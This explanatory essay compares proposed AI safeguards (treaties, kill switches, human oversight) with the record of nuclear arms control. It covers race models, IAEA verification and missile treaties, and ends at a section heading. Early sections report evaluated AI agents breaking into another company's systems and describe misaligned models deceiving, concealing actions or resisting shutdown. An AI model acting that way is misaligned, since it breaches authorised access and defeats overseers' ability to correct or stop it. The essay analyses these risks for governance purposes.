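# AI safety treaties, kill switches and human oversight: what the record of arms control suggests

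## What a treaty, a kill switch and a human in the loop are meant to prevent

AI safety treaties, kill switches and human oversight are safeguards that governments, researchers and campaigners have proposed against a catastrophic failure of artificial intelligence (AI). A treaty would commit states to limits on the AI systems that they or their companies build. A kill switch would stop a system quickly and completely from outside it. Human oversight in its strictest form puts a human in the loop, which means the system cannot act until a person approves the action. All three have precedents. States have signed treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, armed forces keep people in charge of launching missiles, and engineers have fitted emergency stops to machinery for generations. No treaty yet limits how capable an AI system may become, so most of the evidence on how well these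 safeguards would work for AI comes from those earlier uses.

### Routes to a catastrophe

A failure is catastrophic when the harm reaches a whole society or more and people cannot readily undo it. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, reports that some specialists think human extinction is a plausible outcome and others do not. Yoshua Bengio also co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI, which published its preliminary findings in July 2026. He warned at the time that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. Plain error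 could also lead to catastrophe.

Harm that AI causes "on its own" mostly comes from alignment failure, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. This can happen without anyone writing a bad aim into the system, because developers train a model on examples and rewards, and the model can learn something that fits the training but is still wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

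The most extreme failure these safeguards are meant to prevent is loss of control, in which a system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that all three were present in summer 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control to include people passively ceding control as well as AI systems actively undermining it.

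In misuse, the system does what its user asks and the user wants to do harm. Biological weapons are the standard example. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because the companies could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

An AI system can cause harm by mistake, even if its goals are sound and nobody misuses it. If a system that runs part of a power grid or a payment network makes an error, the damage can spread before anyone corrects it. Bengio and colleagues found techniques that lower failure rates, but none that could yet make systems as reliable as critical domains require. Whether such failures count as catastrophes is debatable. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) cites experts who consider a malfunction in national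 infrastructure a serious problem but not a threat to human existence. That seems right for most infrastructure, where operators can repair the damage, but it is much less reassuring when a system informs an irreversible decision, such as whether to launch a nuclear missile.

### Before, during and after

A treaty acts earliest, before anyone builds the dangerous system. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued for intervening at that point in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026. He wrote that developers do not know how their own models work inside, and that no technical method in sight would keep people in control of AI far more capable than humans. If so, a safeguard that relies on overruling a finished system comes too late. He also thinks a ban is enforceable for now, because advanced AI depends on chips from a handful of firms and on data centres that satellites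 can see. He expects that to change within years as algorithms improve and hardware shrinks.

Governments that act early have little evidence to guide them. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they move too soon, or leave society exposed if they wait for proof. A treaty also has to restrict something dual-use, with both peaceful and dangerous purposes, so it burdens medicine and industry too.

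Human approval comes later, when the system exists and is about to act. In the strict version, the human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval. In a looser version, the human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, so it goes ahead even if that person falls asleep. Both versions suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A person who has approved a thousand sound recommendations may barely read the next one before approving it. Early findings from the international report, relayed in heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, also suggest that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking.

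A kill switch is meant to stop a system after something has gone wrong. It works only if somebody notices in time and the switch reaches every running copy. Neither is certain with a misaligned model. Bengio and colleagues write that such a model might give false information, conceal its actions or resist shutdown in order to keep pursuing its goal. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. If the weights are stolen, the company can switch off its own data centre but may have no way to shut down the thief's copy.

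Each of these measures covers only some of the routes to catastrophe. A treaty that caps the capability of frontier models would help against alignment failure and misuse, but not against an ordinary, permitted system that misreads a sensor at a power station. A rule that a human must approve critical decisions works well for the power station but is useless when that human is the attacker. A kill switch is useful for errors and early signs of misalignment, provided the person who controls it is willing to use it.

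### Why states race, and what checking changes

A company or a single government can adopt human approval and kill switches on its own. A treaty needs rivals to agree, and the usual objection is that no state will slow down while another might not. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem with payoffs for two countries that can each restrain or advance their AI development. The first figure in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

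| | B restrains itself | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

In Gan's illustrative example, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Surviving is worth 1 to a country. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the two countries split evenly unless one gets ahead unopposed. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and restraint subtracts 0.2. Joint restraint is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a joint race 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

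Each country gets 2.5 if both hold back and 1.0 if both race. But if B holds back, A can get 3.2 by racing, and if B races, A gets 1.0 by racing too and only 0.6 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1.0, though both would prefer 2.5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Verification, the measures that parties to an agreement use to check whether the others comply, can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose that a country which secretly advances has a chance *p* of being discovered while its rival still has time to respond. If the rival finds out, it resumes its own programme and the cheat gets the race payoff of 1.0. If not, the cheat gets 3.2. The expected payoff from cheating is therefore 1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*). This stops exceeding the 2.5 from honest restraint once *p* reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about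 32%, so a one-in-three chance of discovery is enough to sustain an agreement that would otherwise fail.

That is a surprisingly low bar, but it applies only to a country that weighs its odds. A government that cheated anyway at that level of monitoring would get away with it about 68% of the time, which is a poor result if the thing being built could be catastrophic. The other country must also respond when it discovers the cheating. In Gan's model it would resume its own programme, because racing late is worth 1.0 to it and sitting still is worth 0.6. With other numbers, the threat to resume could be empty. Finally, the burden of monitoring on each country must be smaller than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. In the worked example it is at first. But computing power keeps growing while both sides pause, so a breakout, a dash from permitted activity to the forbidden capability, takes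 less and less time. Monitoring has to become more intense to keep up, and after about 19 months the burden is more than the countries will accept.

Besides costing money, verification can weaken a state's security, because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see things that would help their own side in a war. Gan leaves out this risk. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) discusses it, citing work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that identifies it as the main reason arms control is so rare. Katzke and Futerman think the problem is manageable for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) because states could keep the few enormous training sites separate from their military computing.

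Katzke and Futerman also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race, which they call a trust dilemma instead. They argue that a race to superintelligence risks war between great powers and loss of control, and might overturn even the winner's political system. In their table, joint restraint is worth 10 to each country and no other outcome is worth more than 2, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to advance. The danger is mistrust, since each would still race if it expected the other to. Verification is easier in a trust dilemma because it only has to make each side confident enough that the other is holding back, and the prospect of a renewed race may be enough to enforce the agreement.

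Which picture is right depends on how much governments fear losing control compared with how much they want to win. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, made that comparison the main variable of their model, in which a country that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. When governments think losing control would do little harm, racing is the only stable outcome, especially when the rivals are nearly level. As the perceived harm rises, each side's choice comes to depend on whether it trusts the other to pause, and when the harm seems great enough, each would pause whatever the other did. There is also a case in between where the leader wants to pause but the laggard sees a chance to overtake. The perception matters because governments act on the danger they believe in. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements and opinion polls as signs that the fear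 is growing, though public worry doesn't by itself make a government give up a lead.

These models do not show which game the United States and China are playing. Gan and *The Manhattan Trap* start from opposite points, but both hold that an agreement can be worth keeping even when verification is well short of perfect. They disagree about whether a treaty depends on enforcement, meaning what happens to a party that breaks the rules. It does on the prisoner's-dilemma view, but enforcement hardly matters on the trust view. History can help with this disagreement.

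### Reading the nuclear record

Politicians already draw on that history. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, likened the AI institution that he and other leaders called for in September 2026 to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that they do so because both technologies are dual-use and could harm whole societies, and because competition over AI recalls the Cold War arms race. Scholars who object to the analogy argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware that governments controlled from early on, whereas AI is general-purpose software that private companies develop quickly. They also argue that inspectors would struggle to detect AI, and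 that there is far less agreement about its dangers than there was about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

Hatz thinks the objections are largely correct but weaken the comparison less than the objectors suppose. A method that worked on uranium is still useful to know about even if it cannot work on software. The comparison goes wrong when someone assumes that an institution will perform the same way in a different setting. Asking the same four questions of every treaty or rule helps avoid that mistake: what did it limit, how did anyone check compliance, what happened to violators, and what changed as a result?

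The choice of limit often determines how hard compliance is to check. Inspectors can count missiles and weigh uranium but cannot measure intentions, so many AI proposals limit chips or training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) rather than what the model can do. The method of checking corresponds to the chance of discovery in Gan's model, and the treatment of violators shows whether discovery had consequences that a cheat would want to avoid.

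The hardest question by far is what changed as a result. Miotti observes that no one has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945, and offers this as encouragement for an AI treaty. Treaties are only one possible explanation. McNamara credits mutually assured destruction, each superpower's ability to destroy the other, with lowering the risk of direct war between them, and that ability would have existed without any treaty on the spread of weapons. Nobody can observe a Cold War without the treaties, so the best available substitute is to compare agreements that had inspectors with agreements that had none, and to look at what states did before and after they signed. Rules on human approval are easier to test, because researchers can give people a machine's advice, make some of it wrong, and count how often anyone objects.

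## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) limits who may own nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. All other members promised never to acquire any. In return, the five agreed to pursue disarmament, and all members kept the right to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

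The treaty treats its members unequally. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks all the peaceful nuclear material of members that gave up the bomb, but the five recognized nuclear-weapon states choose which of their own sites to open, and no inspector checks their promise to disarm. The treaty also lets a state get close to a bomb without breaking any rule. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to 3–5% for most power stations and to about 90% for a weapon, and the same centrifuges can do both. The treaty sets no upper limit on enrichment, and a member can leave on three months' notice.

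### From declaration to inspection

Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and surveillance by which the IAEA checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. A state without nuclear weapons must first declare all its nuclear material in peaceful use. It must also give the agency the design of each facility before any material arrives there, so that the agency can decide where to measure. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the full procedures begin only when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so they do not cover mines. A state may also take material out of safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as fuel for submarines, if it makes an arrangement with the agency.

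Inspectors next check the plant's accounts, much as auditors check a warehouse's. For each period, they add what came in to the opening stock, then subtract what went out and what is left. Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 700 kg, ships 720 kg and ends with 74 kg, so that 6 kg is missing. That need not mean theft, because some material sticks to pipes and every scale has an error. If the error is 1% of the 800 kg that the plant handled, it comes to 8 kg, which is enough to explain the gap. The error grows with the amount handled, so accounting is weakest at the largest plants, where someone could take a little at a time and the losses would look like measurement error.

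Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. A broken seal shows that someone has opened a container, and a camera shows who moved what. As long as both keep working, inspectors don't have to measure everything again. If the equipment stops working, the agency loses what it calls continuity of knowledge. Installing new cameras doesn't restore it, because they can't show what happened during the gap.

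During a visit, inspectors compare the records with the material and pick items at random to measure. Suppose a state has swapped 10 of 100 fuel containers for dummies. Inspectors who open four have a 35% chance of finding at least one dummy, and those who open seven have a 53% chance. In Gan's model, a detection chance of about 32% was enough to deter cheating, so opening four would be sufficient. Besides dummies, the IAEA's list of tricks to watch for includes false records and material borrowed from another plant for the inspection.

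Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the dust to laboratories, a method called environmental sampling. Analysts can measure the enrichment of a single microscopic particle of uranium. These particles are very hard to clean away, and an operator that has declared only reactor fuel has to explain a speck of highly enriched uranium.

### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA plans this work around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more). The figures allow for losses in manufacturing.

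The agency also has to notice a theft in time. It estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal weapon parts and sets its detection goals with those times in mind.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
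| The same, as pure compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. Detection time should roughly match conversion time, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. For metal, detection can take much longer than conversion. A state that stole metal just after a monthly check could finish weapon parts almost three weeks before the next one.

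Iran's uranium stockpile shows how this yardstick works. Euronews (2025) reported the IAEA's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% on 13 June 2025. At 60%, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each, so roughly 42 kg of this material counts as enough for one weapon. The stock had grown by 32.3 kg since the agency's previous report in May, which is about three-quarters of a significant quantity. This does not mean that Iran had ten bombs, since it would normally have enriched the uranium further first. But the step from 60% to 90% is short because most of the work of enrichment comes early.

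### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq was a member of the treaty from the start, and for years inspectors found its declared material in order. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put its effort into secret enrichment. Some of that work went on at Tuwaitha, a research centre the inspectors regularly visited, in buildings they had no routine right to enter. They had almost no chance of detecting cheating there, however accurately they counted the fuel in neighbouring buildings.

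The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Security Council made Iraq accept inspections anywhere, and member states gave the inspectors intelligence. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. Over the next few years the IAEA removed Iraq's weapons-usable material and destroyed the equipment. After the invasion of 2003, American-led search teams concluded that Iraq had never rebuilt the programme. The inspections disarmed Iraq, but no government had ever accepted such terms without losing a war.

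The IAEA responded in 1993 with a reform called Programme 93+2. Until then it had mostly checked whether states' declarations were correct. Now it also set out to check whether they were complete, by looking for facilities that states should have reported but did not. The reform led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that adopts it must also report on its mines, its fuel-cycle research and its manufacture of items such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit a much wider range of places, often at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples there.

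The protocol is voluntary. According to the IAEA, it was in force in 136 states by about 2021, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. The agency can reach its "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use, only for these states. For the rest, it can vouch only for the material they have declared, as was the case in Iraq.

### South Africa proves that it has disarmed

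South Africa built six nuclear bombs in the 1970s and 1980s while it was outside the treaty. President F. W. de Klerk had them taken apart, and the country joined the treaty in July 1991. It declared its uranium to the IAEA that year but revealed that it had built the bombs only in March 1993.

The inspectors then had to show that nothing was left, which is much harder than finding something. They used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to calculate how much highly enriched uranium it should have produced, and compared that figure with the uranium on hand. They also reviewed the dismantling records and watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable. The IAEA found no sign that any material was missing or that any part of the programme survived.

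The inspections worked because South Africa wanted them to succeed. It had disarmed largely for reasons unrelated to the treaty: the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, and the white minority government was preparing to give up power. The treaty let South Africa prove that it had disarmed. Without that proof, its neighbours would have had to take a formerly secretive government at its word.

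### North Korea is caught and leaves

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but didn't let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single batch. The IAEA's samples pointed to several batches over several years, and American satellite images showed two sites that looked like hidden waste stores. The agency demanded access to both in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

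The inspectors succeeded at detection, exposing a false declaration within a year of their first visit by using dust, laboratory work and national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence). The response was much weaker. In May the Security Council only called on North Korea to reconsider. The United States then threatened sanctions and considered attacking the reactor before it settled for the Agreed Framework of 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

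The freeze held for eight years. It broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed no sanctions over the withdrawal and acted only when the weapons programme was well advanced. The delay mattered because sanctions may persuade a government not to build a bomb but are much less likely to persuade it to give one up.

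### Iran, from the 2015 deal to the war of 2026

The IAEA has investigated secret nuclear work in Iran twice, from 2002 to 2015 and again since 2019, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to accept closer monitoring than the treaty requires, including of the workshops where it made centrifuge parts. In return, it got relief from sanctions.

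The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021. It also removed the monitoring equipment installed under the deal. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency then lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. That loss is serious because a state with a few hundred unrecorded centrifuges could install them at an undeclared site.

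The newer investigation concerned older activities at three places where inspectors had found signs of undeclared nuclear material. Iran never gave a credible explanation, as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) sets out. The agency judged that all three places had belonged to a structured secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June 2025 its board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in.

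The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants but left the whereabouts of the uranium unknown. The European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors* (2025) says that a new Iranian law suspended inspectors' access on 2 July 2025. Iran and the IAEA agreed in September on how to resume inspections. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* (2026) reports that by February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant under construction. They had not visited any of the bombed ones. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex near Isfahan where Iran stored enriched uranium, but could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

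The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspectors' access shrank further. They visited the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel, in early June and again in September, but have had no access to any other facility since the war began. The IAEA wrote in a November report, quoted in Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material. Inspectors should check material this highly enriched every month, but by December 2026 they had not done so for almost 18 months. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of it, nearly five significant quantities, is still at one site.

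Iran's conditions for letting the inspectors back have varied. In September its president offered to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran to open the bombed sites and accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

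Eslami's complaint is self-serving, but it points to a real problem. The 2025 bombing started a day after the board's finding, and the 2026 war started a day after the IAEA reported renewed activity near the bombed sites, as Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* notes. The timing does not prove that the reports caused the attacks, since wars take more than a day to plan. Still, a government that expects to be bombed after an inspector's report has a strong reason to keep inspectors out, and other governments have seen what happened to Iran.

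### How enforcement works, and where it stops

The IAEA, the usual model in proposals for an international AI agency, cannot punish anyone. Its board of 35 states can vote to find a member in non-compliance and to report it to the Security Council. The Council can order sanctions that bind every country, or authorise force. But any of its five permanent members, which are also the five countries the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons, can veto these decisions. A violator allied with one of them is therefore fairly safe from Council action.

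Iran's case went through this process twice, with very different results. The board reported Iran to the Council in 2006, and the Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear activities. When Iran did not, the Council adopted a series of sanctions, which Russia and China allowed to pass. Those sanctions, together with harsher American and European measures against Iran's oil and banks, helped bring about the 2015 deal.

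The IAEA approved the second report on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, about 15 months after the finding of non-compliance. Russia, China and Niger voted against it. Russia and China also said in a joint statement with Iran that the decision had no legal basis, so the Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

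The negotiators of the 2015 deal foresaw this and built in a way around the veto, called snapback. If a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help bring them back. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Among other things, they freeze Iranian assets abroad and ban arms deals with Iran, according to Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026).

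Snapback formally restored the sanctions but could not make Russia and China carry them out. Both countries say the sanctions ended permanently in October 2025. They rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts that was to monitor the sanctions, and on 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension of its mandate, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). The Council's committee on the Iran sanctions has no chair and cannot work. Russia had already used its veto in March 2024 to end 14 years of expert monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea. An automatic penalty can avoid a veto when it is imposed, but an unwilling power then has many more chances to block its routine enforcement.

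The remaining option is force, which the treaty does not provide for as a penalty. Air strikes set back the nuclear programmes of Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025, at least by destroying equipment. But they also pushed Iraq's programme into hiding and ended inspections at Iran's most important sites. Force led to thorough disarmament only in Iraq after 1991, where it was combined with inspections that could go anywhere.

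### The review conference of 2026

The members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The latest conference, which ended in New York on 22 May 2026, was the third in a row to finish without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the failure largely to one sentence in the draft, which stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on the sentence and Iran rejected it. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president saw no consensus and did not put the text forward.

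Iran was not the only obstacle. Despite their many disagreements, the five nuclear powers worked together to strip specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames their reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously. The drafters dropped a passage on keeping nuclear weapons under human control and, apparently because Russia objected, a paragraph on North Korea. The members' legal duties are unchanged, and they will meet again in 2031. But the states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections partly in exchange for disarmament, and they are getting less and less in return.

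### What the treaty can take credit for

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them. The treaty deserves some credit, but so do alliances. West Germany and Japan could have built a bomb but relied on American protection instead. South Korea and Taiwan each had a secret weapons programme in the 1970s. They stopped mainly because the United States, which protected them and supplied their nuclear industries, put strong pressure on them. Iran signed the 2015 nuclear deal under heavy sanctions, but North Korea, which was poorer and more isolated, built its bomb despite sanctions.

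The treaty's own contribution is narrower. It made a secret weapons programme a breach of a promise and provided inspectors who could document the breach before a nuclear test made it obvious. In North Korea, they did so 13 years before the first test. Without them, the United States would have had suspicions from satellite images but little evidence to show other governments. A handful of cases cannot separate the treaty's effect from that of alliances, so statistical studies try to do this by comparing many countries.

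These cases also bear on the disagreement between Gan and *The Manhattan Trap* over whether a treaty depends on enforcement. South Africa fits the trust view, since it needed only a way to reassure others, but North Korea does not, since it was willing to cheat and then leave the treaty. South Korea and Japan did not build their own bombs after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, largely because they could rely on American protection. Their restraint kept the treaty from breaking down in East Asia, but it also meant that North Korea did not face the renewed arms race that deters cheating in Gan's model.

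## Limits on missiles and bans on nuclear tests

The NPT left the two largest arsenals uninspected, so the United States and the Soviet Union had to work out for themselves how to limit their weapons and check on each other. They began in 1972 by photographing each other's missile fields from orbit. By the 1990s, officers from each country were counting warheads on the other's missiles. Every treaty that limited those missiles has since ended. The agreements on nuclear testing, which rely mostly on distant sensors, have lasted better, although the most ambitious one has never taken effect.

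### From satellites to the factory gate

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced agreements that relied for verification on national technical means alone, such as satellites. SALT I, signed in 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers, meaning underground silos and submarine tubes. The negotiators chose launchers because satellites could count them. A silo takes a long time to dig and is hard to disguise. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) analysed 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties and found ten such promises of non-interference, all in treaties between two states.

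A photograph of a silo does not show how many warheads the missile inside carries. SALT I did not limit warheads, and the United States and the Soviet Union fitted missiles with several warheads each, so their arsenals kept growing under the agreement. SALT II, signed in 1979, tried to solve the counting problem by treating every missile of a given type as carrying several warheads if the country had tested that type with several. The US Senate never ratified the treaty.

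Satellites detected large violations. In 1983 they revealed a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where a companion treaty on missile defence forbade one. The Soviet government denied the breach for six years, then admitted it and agreed to tear the radar down.

For most of the Cold War, Soviet leaders rejected on-site inspection as legalised spying. Mikhail Gorbachev dropped that objection in the 1980s, when both sides had a strong reason to make a deal. Soviet SS-20 missiles threatened Western Europe, and American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could hit Soviet targets within minutes. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. During the talks, the United States had demanded inspections anywhere and at any time. When the Soviet Union showed it might agree, American officials backed away because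 their own intelligence agencies and arms companies did not want Soviet inspectors to have such free access. The two sides settled for inspecting declared sites.

The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged data on the number and location of their missiles. Inspectors checked the figures and watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846, or 2,692 in all. Short-notice inspections went on for another ten years to make sure the sites stayed empty.

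Thirty American inspectors also lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked what came out of the gate, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. The factory had assembled the SS-20 and went on assembling the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike from outside. Satellite images could not show which missile was inside a closed canister, but the inspectors could find out. They measured any vehicle big enough to hold an SS-20, X-rayed missile canisters and had the right to look inside a few each year. Soviet inspectors kept the same watch at the Hercules plant in Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. The resident evaluators that some AI companies now host have a similar role.

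The INF Treaty was easier to verify because it banned a whole class of missile. Finding a single SS-20 would prove a violation, whereas under a cap of 500 an inspector would have to locate 500 others as well. Inspections were also easier to accept because the stakes were lower than for the long-range missiles on which each country's deterrent depended. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, and that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one.

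The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 extended inspections to long-range missiles and bombers. It also required each side to share the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, which helped the other side work out how many warheads a missile could carry.

| Treaty | What it limited | How each side checked the other | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites and other national technical means | Expired in 1977 |
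| INF (1987) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km (none allowed) | The same, plus data exchange, inspections and resident monitors | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START (1991) | 6,000 warheads, by agreed counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers | The same, plus flight-test data | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Satellites, data exchange and 18 inspections a year, but no resident monitors | Expired in 2026 |

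### Counting warheads under New START

New START gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier, a code that its owner had to report to the other side along with the weapon's location. Inspectors could then check a missile's code against the database. An illegal extra missile otherwise looks just like a legal one, but under this system a single missile with an unlisted code, or in the wrong place, was evidence of a breach.

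Each side could make up to ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites, such as storage depots. At a missile base, the hosts first stopped moving missiles and told the inspectors how many warheads each carried. The inspectors then chose a missile, and the hosts opened its nose. Covers over the warheads hid their design, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. If the inspectors suspected that an object declared non-nuclear was a warhead, they could check it with a radiation detector.

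Random checks work on missiles much as they do on the IAEA's fuel containers. If a country had secretly put extra warheads on one in ten of its missiles, inspectors who examined ten missiles a year would have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of finding at least one violation in the first year and an 88% chance over two years. These chances are well above what deters cheating in Gan's model. The inspectors could do this without learning how the warheads worked, which eases the worry that inspections reveal military secrets.

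The count had gaps. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. This largely explains why experts' estimates of each side's deployed warheads, about 1,700 according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections*, exceeded the ceiling of 1,550. Warheads in storage did not count, and no treaty has let American or Russian inspectors watch the other side take a warhead apart. The world's nuclear stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000 today. The treaties deserve some credit, since they made each side confident that the other was cutting its missiles too. But the end of the Cold War also removed much of the reason for having so many weapons, and governments scrapped most of the warheads on their own authority.

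### How the missile treaties ended

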